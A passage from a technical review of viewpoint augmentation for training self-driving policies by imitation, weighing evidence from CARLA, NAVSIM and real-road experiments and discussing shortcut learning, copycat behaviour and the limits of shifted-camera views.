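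### When the lane centre is the wrong target

Suppose the expert passes a parked van with 50 cm to spare, and an augmented view from 10 m before the van is shifted 1 m toward the van's side of the road. To pass safely, the car has to get back to within 50 cm of the expert's path in those 10 m. A pure-pursuit label with a 20 m look-ahead leaves the car 82 cm off the path at the van, so it hits the van. With a 10 m look-ahead, it is 51 cm off and scrapes the side. A 5 m look-ahead would get it past, but only with 12° of steering, and at higher speeds braking would be the right response. If the augmented view comes from right beside the van, the car would already be touching it and no label makes sense.

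The lane centre can also be the wrong label when the expert has left it on purpose. If a van blocks part of the lane and the expert swerves around it, a label based on the lane centre leads into the van, while one based on the expert's path leads past it. Jaeger and colleagues did not face this problem because the lanes in their CARLA tests contained no static obstacles. PilotNet's labellers marked where a driver was avoiding an obstacle, and the team used some of the labellers' marks to filter and select training data.

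During a lane change, the same view can require opposite responses. A car travelling at 20 m/s and moving left at 1 m/s points about 3° to the left. When it is 1 m from the centre of its old lane, the expert's label is a path that continues left. Shifting a frame from ordinary driving in that lane 1 m to the left and turning it by 3° produces almost the same image, but with a label that leads back to the right. A network that receives only the image cannot match both labels and will tend to predict a path between them.

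The policy's output therefore has to depend on which manoeuvre is under way. PilotNet predicts seven paths at once: one for staying in the lane, four for the first and second halves of lane changes to either side, and two for forks in the road. A separate navigation system chooses among them. Each path has its own label, so training the network to return to the lane does not teach it to abandon a lane change.

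## Does viewpoint augmentation improve driving in tests?

To measure the effect of viewpoint augmentation, researchers have to train the same policy with and without it, let both versions drive, and repeat the training enough times to see how much the results vary by chance. Few have done all of this. Toromanoff and colleagues called augmentation mandatory but published no run without it. Pan and colleagues published such a run, but their system followed another car rather than a road. The best evidence on ordinary driving comes from Jaeger and colleagues, who trained every version of their CARLA policy three times and tested each trained network three times.

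### Three training runs for every version

Jaeger and colleagues trained a network called TransFuser, which combines camera and lidar data, on six CARLA towns and tested it in two others, on four routes, each in four kinds of weather. In the augmented versions, about half the training images came from the shifted and rotated second camera. They repeated one comparison on a benchmark of 36 routes with dense traffic, in towns used in training.

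The experiments also varied how the encoder's features reach the part of the network that predicts waypoints. The original TransFuser averages an 8 × 8 grid of features into a single list of numbers, which discards most information about where things are. The alternative, a transformer decoder, takes the 64 cells as separate inputs and keeps their positions.

| Route input and decoder | Towns | Augmentation | Driving score | Route completion (%) | Collisions with static objects per km |
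|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation command, averaged features | New | No | 32 ± 8 | 56 ± 12 | – |
| Navigation command, averaged features | New | Yes | 35 ± 3 | 54 ± 4 | – |
| Target point, transformer decoder | New | No | 43 ± 6 | 93 ± 3 | 0.55 |
| Target point, transformer decoder | New | Yes | 49 ± 8 | 90 ± 4 | 0.10 |
| Target point, transformer decoder | Familiar | No | 57 ± 3 | 90 ± 3 | 0.19 |
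| Target point, transformer decoder | Familiar | Yes | 66 ± 4 | 94 ± 2 | 0.07 |

The figure after each ± is the standard deviation across the three training runs. An average over three runs varies less than a single run does, so the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2+s_2^2}{3}},$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two standard deviations. For the target-point policy in new towns, this is 5.8 points, about as large as the measured gain of 6. Another three runs of each version could easily have shown no gain. In the familiar towns, the gain is 9 points and the standard error 2.9. With three runs on each side, a difference has to be about 2.8 times its standard error to pass the usual 5% test, and this one just does. The policy with navigation commands gained 3 points with a standard error of 4.9, and its route completion did not rise at all.

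The driving score also counts running red lights and collisions in traffic, which better lane keeping may not prevent. Collisions with static objects, such as poles, measure lane keeping more directly. In CARLA, these objects stand only outside the lanes, so a car that hits one has left its lane. Augmentation cut these collisions by a factor of five in new towns.

Jaeger and colleagues give no spread for this figure, but we can estimate how many collisions it represents. Sixteen combinations of route and weather, each driven nine times at about 1.5 km per drive, come to roughly 200 km. Over that distance, the policy would have hit about 110 static objects without augmentation and about 20 with it. A difference this large is unlikely to come from random variation in the counts alone. However, the 144 drives covered only four routes, so many of the collisions may have happened at the same few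 places.

In the familiar towns, static collisions also fell, by a factor of nearly three, and collisions with other vehicles fell from 0.93 to 0.64 per km. A car that stays in its lane should hit fewer oncoming vehicles. But the moved camera also doubles the number of different training images, which may have helped the network detect vehicles, so better recovery may not explain the whole gain.

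The weak result with navigation commands has several possible explanations. The navigation-command policy left its route about once per kilometre with or without augmentation. CARLA records a route deviation when the car takes a wrong turn or strays more than 30 m from the lane, and practice with offsets of up to 1 m teaches a policy little about either. The policy also used averaged features, so it may have been unable to use what the off-centre images showed. Jaeger and colleagues did not test augmentation on a policy that combines navigation commands with a transformer decoder, so their results can't separate the effect of the route input from that of the decoder.

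### Steering towards the target point

Without augmentation, replacing the navigation command with a target point raised TransFuser's route completion from 56 ± 12 to 84 ± 7 and eliminated route deviations. This gain of 28 points is 3.5 times its standard error. The same change in AIM, a simpler network without lidar, raised route completion from 50 ± 3 to 86 ± 8. AIM's driving score stayed almost the same (27 and 26) because the car drove further but committed more infractions.

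Jaeger and colleagues looked for the cause by forcing cars out of their lanes and plotting the waypoints that the policies then predicted. The waypoints stretched towards the nearest target point, even though the training data contained no such situation. When the researchers steered the car onto the pavement in one test, TransFuser and TCP, which both use target points, drove back to the lane, but the version of TransFuser with navigation commands got stuck.

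The expert's path always passes through the target points, so the rule "head for the next target point" fits the training data well. A car that follows this rule returns to the lane centre without having to recognise the lane in the image. If its heading is off by half a degree, it drifts only 26 cm over the 30 m to the next target point, and then uses the point to correct its course. The theory of imitation learning predicts that errors grow over a long drive, but they have little chance to do so on a route with these target points.

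The same rule fails when the target point is far away and the road bends before reaching it. Suppose the road runs straight for 15 m, then turns left at a right angle, and the next target point is 15 m beyond the corner. The straight line to that point is 45° to the left of the car's heading and passes 10.6 m from the corner. A car that follows this line drives over whatever lies inside the bend. Jaeger and colleagues show a milder version of this error in TransFuser and TCP, at night in a town that neither model had been trained on. Both models predicted waypoints that tilted towards the target point and took the car into the oncoming lane.

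In this situation, the road map that TransFuser predicts as a side task was quite accurate. The encoder had detected the bend, but the waypoint predictor relied on the target point instead. Averaging the features probably contributed to this, because the car steered correctly in the same scene when a transformer decoder replaced the averaging. Route completion rose by 9 points with the new decoder, and static collisions in new towns fell from 1.04 to 0.55 per km before any augmentation.

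The transformer decoder reduces the shortcut but does not remove it. In a version built for this measurement, the target point received on average 25% of the decoder's attention (the weights with which it combines its inputs), 16.5 times what it would receive if attention were spread equally. The final policy steered to the same side as the target point 92% of the time, but this is weak evidence of the shortcut because the expert did so 93% of the time.

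High route completion in CARLA is therefore weak evidence that a policy can estimate its lane position from the image. Nguyen and colleagues saw more route deviations after weakening the target point's influence, which is consistent with the policy relying on target points instead. This shortcut also depends on accurate maps and positioning. CARLA's simulated satellite receiver has an average error of about 70 cm, which a filter reduces to less than 10 cm. On a real road with a less accurate map, a policy that steers toward target points would aim for the wrong place.

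### Recovery without synthetic views

In *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, Kieto (2026) trained a small network of 1.36 million weights by behaviour cloning on 3.3 hours of autopilot driving. The training deliberately left out synthetic recovery views and used no data from the learned agent's own drives. The policy drove alone on the road for hours without collisions or human help. Even without augmentation, the car sometimes recovered after leaving its lane or the road, steering back into its lane and continuing along its route.

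Kieto suggests that the policy learned this from how the recordings began. The data consist of 448 clips of 30 seconds, each starting with the car up to 25 cm off-centre and turned by up to 3°. This was meant to vary the routes, but the autopilot had to correct the errors, and the policy may have extended the correction to larger ones. If each correction took about 2 seconds, the data contain around 15 minutes of them. The starting offsets have a standard deviation of only 14 cm, less than the 20 cm that human drivers show throughout a drive.

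Another explanation is the route input, which is much more detailed than a target point every 30 m. The policy receives 25 points on the lane centre, spaced 2 m apart, in coordinates relative to the car. The simulator calculates them from its own map and the car's true position. A car 2 m to the right of the lane centre receives points that start 2 m to its left, so it can find its way back without using the camera. The camera images also show the route, because the software drew the points into the scene while recording.

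Kieto acknowledges both problems and does not claim to have shown systematic recovery. Nobody counted how often the car recovered or failed to. A proposed test would start the car up to 3 m off-centre and turned by up to 30°, and check whether it settles in the lane within 5 seconds. Running this test on policies trained with and without the varied starting positions would show whether those positions matter. Removing the lane points would show how much the policy relies on them.

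### Side views that a network predicts

The policies that Sharma and colleagues tested had no target points, so they provide a cleaner test of lane keeping, though a much smaller one. Their method changes the viewpoint after the encoder has turned the image into features. Write $z(I_c)$ for the features of the centre camera's image. A second network, $M$, learns to predict the features that the left camera's image would have:

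$$M_{c\to l}\big(z(I_c)\big)\approx z(I_l).$$

Training $M$ requires some recordings from side cameras. Afterwards, the driving data can come from a single camera, because $M$ predicts the features for the other views. The policy trains on both the real and the predicted features.

Sharma and colleagues compared this with training on the centre camera alone and with training on real side cameras. They also trained $M$ twice, once in the test area and once on a highway among green hills that looked nothing like the test town. A person or program intervened whenever the car left its lane.

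| Training views for the CARLA car | Interventions | Average distance from the path |
|---|---|---|
| Centre camera only | 8 | 4.00 m |
| Predicted side views, $M$ trained on a highway | 6 | 2.66 m |
| Predicted side views, $M$ trained in the test area | 5 | 2.61 m |
| Real side cameras | 4 | 2.25 m |

This is the order we would expect if extra viewpoints help and real images work better than predicted ones. But the table gives only one result per version and no measure of spread. Two equally good policies that need 12 interventions between them would split them 8 to 4 or more unevenly about 39% of the time by chance. None of the cars drove well, either. Even the best averaged more than 2 m from its path, about the distance from the centre of a CARLA lane to its edge.

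A test with a real wheeled robot gave a clearer result. The robot left a path of more than 500 m 9 times after training on the centre camera alone, once after training with predicted views, and once after training with real side cameras. If two policies were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 9 to 1 would occur about 2% of the time. This calculation treats each departure as independent and ignores differences between training runs, so it makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is.

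In further comparisons in CARLA, adding random noise to the centre camera's images also improved steering, though usually by less than the predicted views did. Some of the gain from viewpoint augmentation may therefore come from more varied training data in general. Sharma and colleagues also got less improvement in CARLA when they replaced the learned $M$ with a random network or a fixed shift of the features. Apparently, extra examples with adjusted steering labels are not enough, and the features have to resemble those of the real off-centre view.

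Sharma and colleagues trained all their policies with DAgger, adding data from the learned agent's own driving in each round. The advantage of the side views was greatest in the first rounds and shrank as the rounds continued. We would expect this if both methods supply the correctly labeled off-path images that the recordings lack, because artificial images add less once the car has collected its own.

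### Rotated views of recorded scenes

Yao and colleagues tested rotated views on NAVSIM, a benchmark of scenes recorded on real roads. Their planner, DriveSuprim, scores 8,192 candidate paths, keeps the best 256 and scores those again more carefully. They also trained it on versions of each scene rotated by up to 30° to either side.

The planner scored 87.1 out of 100 with every component included and 86.4 without the rotated views. Removing those views lowered the subscore for keeping to the lane from 97.0 to 96.4 and the subscore for staying on drivable ground from 98.6 to 98.3. Yao and colleagues report only one result per version, so the 0.7-point difference in the overall score could be due to chance.

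The gain also seems to depend on self-distillation, which uses a teacher network whose weights are a running average of the main network's. The teacher receives only the original images, and its scores soften the labels used to train the main network. With rotated views but without self-distillation, the planner scored 85.6. Another series of runs, which apparently used neither, reached 86.4 with the two-stage selection alone. If so, rotated views lowered the score by 0.8 points on their own and raised it by 0.7 when combined with self-distillation, though both differences are small.

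The complete method helped most in turns, where the augmentation was meant to help. It outscored an earlier planner, Hydra-MDP++, by 2.9 points in scenes with sharp left turns, 2.0 in scenes with sharp right turns and 0.9 in the rest. The method also includes two-stage selection and self-distillation, so these comparisons do not show how much the rotated views contributed.

NAVSIM simulates the planned path and scores it, but gives the planner no new images along the way. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether the car would recover from its own errors. They mainly show whether more examples of turning lead to better plans from ordinary positions.

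### Tests with a moved camera

Some tests of viewpoint augmentation address a different problem, which is how to use one policy in cars whose cameras sit in different places. Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained such a policy in *VR-Drive*. Their network converts the current camera images into 3D Gaussians in a single pass and renders the scene from a random new camera position. This is fast enough to create new views during training, whereas the usual method of fitting the Gaussians to each scene took them more than 8 hours per sequence.

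They used the slow method to render 146 recorded sequences from nuScenes, a dataset of real driving, with five new camera mountings that changed only the camera's pitch, height or forward position. The policy planned a path from each frame. The test measured the distance between the planned path and the recorded one, averaged over the next three seconds, and how often the planned path would have led to a collision.

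Averaged over the new mountings, *VR-Drive* had a path error of 0.68 m and a collision rate of 0.11%, compared with 0.91 m and 0.30% for the same network without any of the new components. Using the rendered views as training input accounted for only part of the difference, reducing the path error from 0.90 to 0.79 m and the collision rate from 0.26% to 0.19%. On the original mounting, it made both slightly worse, from 0.59 to 0.63 m and from 0.07% to 0.10%. Further components, which align the features of rendered and original views, brought the remaining improvement and eliminated the decline in performance on the original mounting.

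The policy also worked to some degree with mountings outside its training range. Cho and colleagues repeated the training with smaller changes, such as tilts between −5° and +2°, so that no test mounting fell within the range. The collision rate rose only from 0.11% to 0.13%, but the path error rose from 0.68 to 0.82 m, which eliminated more than half of the improvement over the basic network. Training on a wider range than necessary made almost no difference.

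Path error, however, is a doubtful measure of driving. AD-MLP, a network that receives the car's own motion but no images, had the lowest path error in the comparison, 0.29 m at every mounting. But in a closed-loop test in CARLA, it completed a third of its routes and had a driving score of 14.

The other CARLA results are more informative. *VR-Drive* scored 84 with the original mounting and 88 on average with the new ones, while the basic network fell from 76 to 48. TCP scored 93 with its original camera, 5 when the camera tilted by −10° and 0 when it was 70 cm lower. Scores for individual mountings are unreliable, because the test used only a fifth of an existing set of short routes and Cho and colleagues report no spread. For example, *VR-Drive* scored 98 with the camera a metre higher than in the recordings, 14 points more than with the original mounting. But its average advantage of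 40 points over the basic network with the new mountings is too large to attribute to such variation.

The car can drift in this test, as in any closed-loop test. Only the comparison using the original camera separates the effect of drift from that of a changed camera mounting. In that comparison, *VR-Drive* scored 8 points more than the basic network. The scores vary too much for an 8-point difference to be convincing evidence, and the policy's training did not include the sideways shifts or yaw that would explain such a gain.

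### Features from a 3D foundation model

*Towards Viewpoint-Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving with 3D Foundation Model Priors* tries to solve the mounting problem without augmented images. It adds information from Depth Anything 3 (DA3), a large pretrained network that estimates distances from images, to the existing planner World4Drive. The planner receives some of DA3's internal features and a 3D position for each pixel, calculated from the estimated distance and the camera's mounting parameters. The evaluation uses the same rendered nuScenes images as *VR-Drive*. Each cell below gives the path error and the collision rate.

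| Camera | *VR-Drive* | World4Drive | World4Drive with DA3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 m, 0.06% | 0.48 m, 0.26% | 0.49 m, 0.32% |
| Pitch +5° | 0.60 m, 0.06% | 0.83 m, 0.48% | 0.54 m, 0.30% |
| Pitch −10° | 0.70 m, 0.11% | 0.64 m, 0.36% | 0.69 m, 0.21% |
| 1 m higher | 0.69 m, 0.11% | 1.06 m, 1.29% | 0.63 m, 0.42% |
| 70 cm lower | 0.69 m, 0.14% | 5.01 m, 5.44% | 0.90 m, 0.46% |
| 1 m forward | 0.72 m, 0.13% | 7.10 m, 6.40% | 6.61 m, 5.21% |

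DA3 helped World4Drive with most new camera mountings, particularly lower ones, but did not make it as robust as *VR-Drive*, whose path error never rose more than 12 cm above its value at the original mounting. With DA3, World4Drive had a lower path error than *VR-Drive* at three of the five new mountings but more collisions at all five. It also had about five times as many collisions as *VR-Drive* at the original mounting. Much of the difference in collisions therefore comes from the underlying planners rather than from how they handle new viewpoints.

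The planner failed with the camera 1 m further forward because the new mounting parameters produced unfamiliar 3D positions. When the researchers kept the new images but gave the planner the old parameters for calculating 3D positions, the path error fell from 6.61 to 0.51 m and the collision rate from 5.21% to 0.29%, both close to the results with the original camera. The planner could therefore handle the new images, including any rendering flaws. Much of the loss in Klinghoffer and colleagues' experiments also came from unfamiliar mounting parameters, a problem that a drifting car does not have.

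## Where does viewpoint augmentation stop working?

A policy trained on views from up to 1 m off the path, turned by up to 5°, has no training examples outside that range, and a car can leave the range quickly. At 10 m/s, a car that is 50 cm off-centre and pointing 5° away from the lane will be more than 1 m off-centre in just over half a second. Some of the training may carry over to slightly larger errors, but Cho and colleagues' planner lost more than half of its improvement in path error when the test mountings lay outside its training range.

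Training on larger shifts requires only computing time in CARLA, but with real recordings the image errors grow in proportion to the shift. The table gives two of these errors for reprojection with a depth map and a focal length of 1,000 pixels.

| Sideways shift | Misplacement of a post 10 m away that the depth map puts at 11 m | Gap beside a parked car 10 m away, with a wall 50 m away behind it |
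|---|---|---|
| 50 cm | 5 pixels | 40 pixels |
| 1 m | 9 pixels | 80 pixels |
| 2 m | 18 pixels | 160 pixels |
| 4 m | 36 pixels | 320 pixels |

At this focal length, PilotNet's 53° strip is about 1,000 pixels wide, so at 4 m the invented content beside one parked car fills almost a third of it. Goff and colleagues typically stay below 4 m for this reason.

Four metres is the full width of a CARLA lane, which is enough for lane keeping but doesn't help after a wrong turn. A car in the wrong street is tens of metres from the recorded path, and no shifted image from the correct street shows what its camera sees. Nguyen and colleagues' best network completed 87% of a set of short CARLA routes without an infraction, compared with 97% for the expert. They attribute the gap largely to errors that build up and to the inability of cloned policies to recover after leaving the route.

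### Distortions that reveal the shift

The distortion in a warped image and the correct label both depend on the viewpoint shift. A network can therefore learn to predict the training labels from the distortion instead of the road, but the images it receives when driving on a real road don't have this distortion.

In mid-2019, Bojarski and colleagues found that PilotNet's average distance between failures kept rising in the Augmented Resimulator, their test on warped video, while its driving on real roads became less stable. The first clue was that networks trained only to stay in their lane made perfect lane changes in the simulator. Some recordings of lane changes were accidentally included in the test set. The warp distorts the image least when the simulated car is exactly where the recorded car was, so a network that steered towards the least distorted view followed the human driver into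 the next lane.

The simulator could not expose the problem by itself, because it used the same warp as the training data and rewarded the same shortcut. The team therefore drove a stretch of the Garden State Parkway in New Jersey twice, once near the left edge of the lane and once near the right edge, and ran the network on both recordings. If the human driver's average offset is $h$ to the left in one recording and $h$ to the right in the other, their score simplifies to

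$$\text{score}=\frac{|y_L-y_R|}{2h}\times 100\%,$$

where $y_L$ and $y_R$ are the simulated car's average offsets in the two runs, counted as positive to the left. Suppose the driver was 60 cm off-centre each time. A simulated car that averages 40 cm to the left in the first run and 20 cm to the right in the second scores 50%. A car that is 10 cm too far left in both runs scores 0%, because its error has nothing to do with the recorded driver's position.

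By this measure, switching from human paths to lane-centre labels nearly eliminated the shortcut, and the retrained networks drove well on the road. PilotNet's random choice among several cameras should also help. With three cameras 50 cm apart, the distortion from a 30 cm warp to the left could belong to a view 20 cm to the right of the centre camera, 30 cm to its left or 80 cm to its left, and each needs a different correction. Bojarski and colleagues give no separate result for the random camera choice. The method would fail if the network could recognise which camera took the original image.

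More accurate geometry would probably not remove the shortcut. Bojarski and colleagues saw networks use it even on synthetic images of a flat world, where the flat-road assumption is correct and lamp posts do not lean. They attribute this to pixel-level effects that people can't see.

Goff and colleagues encountered the same shortcut with depth-based reprojection. Their remedy limits how much information the encoder can pass to the rest of the policy. During training, they add random noise to the encoder's features. A feature with signal-to-noise ratio $\text{SNR}$ can then carry at most

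$$\tfrac12\log_2(1+\text{SNR})$$

bits per frame. If the signal and the noise are equally strong, this is half a bit, and 1,400 such features would carry 700 bits, which is roughly the total that Goff and colleagues allow.

Encoding the camera's shift to the nearest centimetre over a range of 4 m takes only about 9 bits, so this limit is not tight enough to exclude the shortcut by itself. It presumably works because the encoder learns to predict lane lines, road edges and the car ahead, and has little capacity left for faint distortions that do not help with those tasks.

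The policy passed all 24 lane-position tests in MetaDrive, a separate simulator that draws its own images and so contains no reprojection errors. This is the best evidence that the remedy works, but Goff and colleagues do not report results for a policy trained without the noise, so the encoder's ordinary training might have been enough to pass the tests.

### Hidden areas, reflections and headlights

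When a shifted viewpoint exposes an area that a van hid from the original camera, inpainting usually fills it with more road or pavement, even if a child was standing there. The augmented images therefore train the policy to return to the lane, but not to respond to objects visible only from the new position.

When the camera moves, reflections move differently from the surface they appear on. If a camera is 1.5 m above a wet road and a street lamp 8 m high is 40 m ahead, the lamp's reflection appears on the road about 6.3 m ahead. If the camera shifts by 1 m, the reflection should move by 25 pixels, like any object 40 m away. Reprojection moves it by 158 pixels, as if it were painted on the road.

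At night, the car's own headlights cause a similar error. The beams move with the car, so a bright patch straight ahead should stay in the same part of the image when the car shifts sideways. Reprojection instead leaves the patch where the recorded car lit the road. A 1 m shift misplaces a patch 10 m ahead by 100 pixels, and the patch's position reveals the shift. Goff and colleagues call lighting a major limitation for night scenes, though they do not measure its effect on driving.

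### Traffic that does not react

Other vehicles in a recording repeat what they did when the expert was driving, even if the policy drives differently. This rarely matters for a single shifted image, because the image shows one moment and a steering correction covers only the next second or two. It matters much more when the policy drives through a recording for several seconds. Goff and colleagues call this lack of reaction the counterfactual problem.

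Suppose the recorded car cruises at 15 m/s with another vehicle 20 m behind it, and the simulated car brakes at 3 m/s². The vehicle behind hits it after 3.7 seconds, although a real driver would have slowed down. A policy trained on such collisions could learn not to brake when another vehicle is following.

Engineers can avoid this by giving the other vehicles a driving policy of their own. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (Zhou, Shi and Li, 2025) presents a simulator built on recorded traffic, in which the other vehicles can either replay their recorded paths or follow a rule that adjusts their speed to the car ahead. The planner receives positions and a map, so the simulator does not have to render images of the changed traffic, as it would for a camera-based policy.

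### Speed and timing

An expert approaching a stationary queue at 15 m/s might brake at 3 m/s² and stop after 37.5 m. A learned agent that starts braking late ends up in situations the expert never faced.

| Delay before braking | Distance left | Agent's speed | Expert's speed at the same place | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 30 m | 15 m/s | 13.4 m/s | 3.8 m/s² |
| 1 s | 22.5 m | 15 m/s | 11.6 m/s | 5 m/s² |
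| 1.5 s | 15 m | 15 m/s | 9.5 m/s | 7.5 m/s² |

The expert passed through all these places, so the recording already contains the views. It has no examples of them at 15 m/s with the harder braking that this speed requires, and moving the camera cannot create such examples.

If a policy takes one image and a speed reading, engineers could raise the reading and calculate a new braking label. This is harder if the policy infers speed from several frames. Engineers could make the car appear to travel at 15 m/s instead of 11.6 by choosing recorded frames that are further apart, but then all the other traffic would also appear to move 29% faster. A car that reaches a junction two seconds late may also find a different light and different cars crossing, but a shifted camera still shows the junction at the recorded moment.

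Systems that rely on shifted views often use a separate system to control speed. PilotNet's first test car used its factory adaptive cruise control, and openpilot uses a conventional radar-assisted controller to follow the car ahead. Goff and colleagues tested only steering. Toromanoff and colleagues noted in 2019 that methods for adding failure cases to imitation data were mostly limited to lane keeping and lateral control.

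The paper's reinforcement learning experiments show that viewpoint augmentation does not by itself teach an agent when to brake. In one comparison, every agent used the same encoder, trained with viewpoint augmentation. An agent rewarded for keeping to a constant target speed passed only 31% of traffic lights correctly, even though running a red light ended the attempt with a penalty. When the reward used lower target speeds near red lights and obstacles, agents passed more than 98% correctly, and the share of pedestrians passed without a collision rose from 42% to about 80%.

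### Policies that copy their own past motion

Drivers mostly continue what they were doing a moment ago, so a network that can tell what the car was doing can predict the expert's next action well without learning the reasons for it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard can learn to brake whenever the light is on. It scores well on recordings, but on the road the light stays off until the network itself brakes, so it doesn't brake for a pedestrian. If the dashboard is masked, the network has to base its braking on the pedestrian instead.

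De Haan and colleagues call the problem causal misidentification. Others call it causal confusion or, when the network copies the previous action, the copycat problem. De Haan and colleagues tested it in simple control tasks and Atari games by adding the previous action to the network's input. In Pong, for example, they showed the last move as a small number on the screen. The network that saw the previous action had a lower error on held-out recordings than the one that didn't, but earned lower rewards when it played.

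They also cite an experiment by Wang and others, who trained two driving networks in the video game GTA V, one with the car's past path as input and one without. The network with the past path predicted held-out data better (a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99, where lower is better). When it drove, it covered about half the distance of the other network and needed more interventions, averaging 2.9 (with a spread of 1.8 between runs) against 1.3 (with a spread of 0.8). Both spreads are wide. Wang and others had deliberately disturbed the expert's driving while recording, so the data already included some recoveries, but the network with the past path still drove worse.

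The most visible symptom is a car that stops and never starts again. Suppose an expert waits 30 seconds at a red light, recorded at ten frames per second. The expert stays still in 299 of the 300 frames and goes in one. A policy that always stays still when its speed is zero would never leave the light, but it would be wrong on only 0.3% of these frames.

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found this behaviour in CARLA and named it the inertia problem. Their network received only one image and the car's speed, but the speed was enough for it to use the shortcut without past frames. Adding more recordings does not reliably fix the problem, because most of the added hours show the same few simple behaviours. Codevilla and colleagues found that driving in unfamiliar conditions could even get worse as the dataset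 grew.

Viewpoint augmentation helps a little with steering. If a shifted image comes with a corrected steering label but an unchanged record of past steering, that record predicts the label less well. Augmentation doesn't help with speed in the same way. A stationary car's shifted views all keep the original label, "stay still", so each one adds another example that reinforces the shortcut of predicting the label from the past.

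Codevilla and colleagues reduced the problem by training the network to predict the car's speed from the image as a side task. The encoder then has to pick up visible clues to speed, such as free road or the state of a traffic light, and the policy depends less on the speed reading. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes a network that first predicts whether the car should stop or go and then chooses the driving command. With this network, the car rarely stood still until time ran out, though it still sometimes did so at traffic lights. The problem was less common in traffic, where other vehicles moving could prompt the car to start.

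The simplest remedy is to give the policy only a single frame, which removes the information that makes copying possible. *End-to-end Autonomous Vehicle Following System using Monocular Fisheye Camera* (2025) describes single-frame input as still the preferred solution among leading imitation methods. However, one frame does not show how fast other vehicles are moving.

Giving an agent only one frame can greatly reduce its performance. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, in the *Supplementary materials* to their 2019 paper, compared reinforcement learning agents that received one frame or four. The single-frame agent crossed 30% of intersections and the four-frame agent 64%, although the single-frame figure comes from one training run. The head of their network also received the last four speeds and steering angles, which in imitation learning would encourage the network to copy its past actions.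 Reinforcement learning discourages this because standing still without cause ends the attempt with a penalty.

De Haan and colleagues instead try to find out which inputs matter. They train one network to work with any subset of its inputs, let it act with different subsets, and keep the subset that earns the most reward or agrees best with an expert on selected states. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) notes that they demonstrated this approach in simplified settings with an artificially added nuisance input. Its own method targets only the previous action and needs no interaction with the environment during training.

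Papers from 2025 and 2026 still treat the problem as unsolved. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) attributes the problem to network designs that give the planner direct access to the car's own speed and motion, and proposes processing this information in a separate branch from the scene. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) uses the network's perception results to supervise its planning. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) argues that attempts to separate causes from correlations still struggle in complex scenes, and that adding a language model may introduce new shortcuts through the text.

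Progress is hard to judge from benchmarks because a policy can often score well by relying on the car's own motion. Nguyen and colleagues report that a small network given this motion but no images scores 65.6 on the first version of NAVSIM, where their best camera-based network scores 86.4. On a harder test from the second version, which adds views from altered positions, the same two kinds of network score 12.7 and 31.4. Relying on motion alone earns a much lower score there, although the scenes are also more difficult.

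Zhou and colleagues designed a test in which copying past motion should fail. They pair the same second of recorded driving from the Waymo Open Dataset with several different goals, which the planner might reach by going straight, turning or changing lanes. Continuing the past motion cannot be right for all of these goals. They report that a planner combining imitation with reinforcement learning did clearly better on this benchmark than one trained by imitation alone.

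### Experts that know more than the learner

When a scripted expert brakes for a pedestrian hidden from the camera, shifting the viewpoint produces more images with the same braking label. Unless a new view happens to reveal the pedestrian, these images still do not show why the expert braked.

Nguyen and colleagues modified an expert to avoid such mismatches. It ignores pedestrians and vehicles that the learner's camera can't see, given the weather and time of day, and responds only to traffic lights in the camera's view. The network sees speed limit signs only occasionally, so the expert drives no faster than nearby traffic even where the limit is higher. To allow for the learner's less precise estimates, the expert slows down at night and in heavy rain, brakes for visible hazards nearby without waiting for a predicted collision, and leaves more room for oncoming vehicles when it turns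 across their path.

The change raised the driving score on long routes from 22.5 to 34.1 on the Longest6 v2 benchmark, a gain of more than four times its standard error over three training runs. Both versions of the expert score 73 there, so the change closed a little under a quarter of the gap between learner and expert, and that part of the gap had nothing to do with the camera's position.

Nguyen and colleagues next changed how the network used the target point, which earlier CARLA policies had used as a shortcut back to the lane. In the old network, the target point entered late, through a small layer that had little room for information about the scene. If the target lay in the next lane, the car steered hard towards it regardless of traffic. If it lay behind the car, as can happen in a roundabout, the predicted path broke down completely. Removing that layer and letting the target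 point interact with the scene features earlier raised the score to 40.7. Giving the network the previous, current and next target points raised it to 42.1. This second gain was too small to distinguish from chance on these routes but was clearer on short ones.

Route deviations increased because the network no longer pulled the car back to the target point and had not learned another way to return. Off-path training therefore matters more for a policy that relies less on target points.

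### Glare and unfamiliar towns

Images can also be unfamiliar when the car is centered in its lane. For example, the frozen encoder that Toromanoff and colleagues trained in a limited range of weather mistook sun reflections for obstacles. The table gives the percentage of routes completed in the training town on the NoCrash benchmark, which Codevilla and colleagues introduced. The table includes Learning by Cheating, a system trained by imitation.

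| Traffic | Toromanoff and colleagues, training weather | Toromanoff and colleagues, new weather | Learning by Cheating, training weather | Learning by Cheating, new weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 36 | 97 | 87 |
| Regular | 96 | 34 | 93 | 87 |
| Dense | 70 | 26 | 71 | 63 |

The two columns for Toromanoff and colleagues come from different agents, and the first had trained in all kinds of weather, so the drop between the columns does not measure the effect of new weather alone. But they traced most of the second agent's failures in new weather to the car standing still in front of reflections until time ran out. That agent completed every route of an older benchmark in its new weather, so it could still drive in general. Moving the camera changes where lane markings appear in the image, but it does not add low sun to a dataset that lacks it. Toromanoff and colleagues suggest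 improving the encoder's supervised training, particularly its segmentation.

New streets can be as difficult for a driving policy as new weather. Nguyen and colleagues tested their improved network on routes averaging 12 km in a large CARLA town. On a version of the driving score adjusted for route length, the network scored 14.7 when its training data included that town and 4.0 when it did not. The scripted expert they started from scored 58.5.

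## What do reconstructed scenes and learned world models add?

Reprojection builds each shifted image from one recorded frame, sometimes adding information from earlier ones. Two newer approaches use much more recorded data. A reconstruction combines all the frames of a drive into one 3D model of the street, which a program can render from new positions. A world model is a network that learns from many drives to generate the next camera image from past images and the car's motion. Both can supply single off-path images for training, and both can let a policy drive for several seconds and receive the images that result from its own steering.

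### Building a street from coloured blobs

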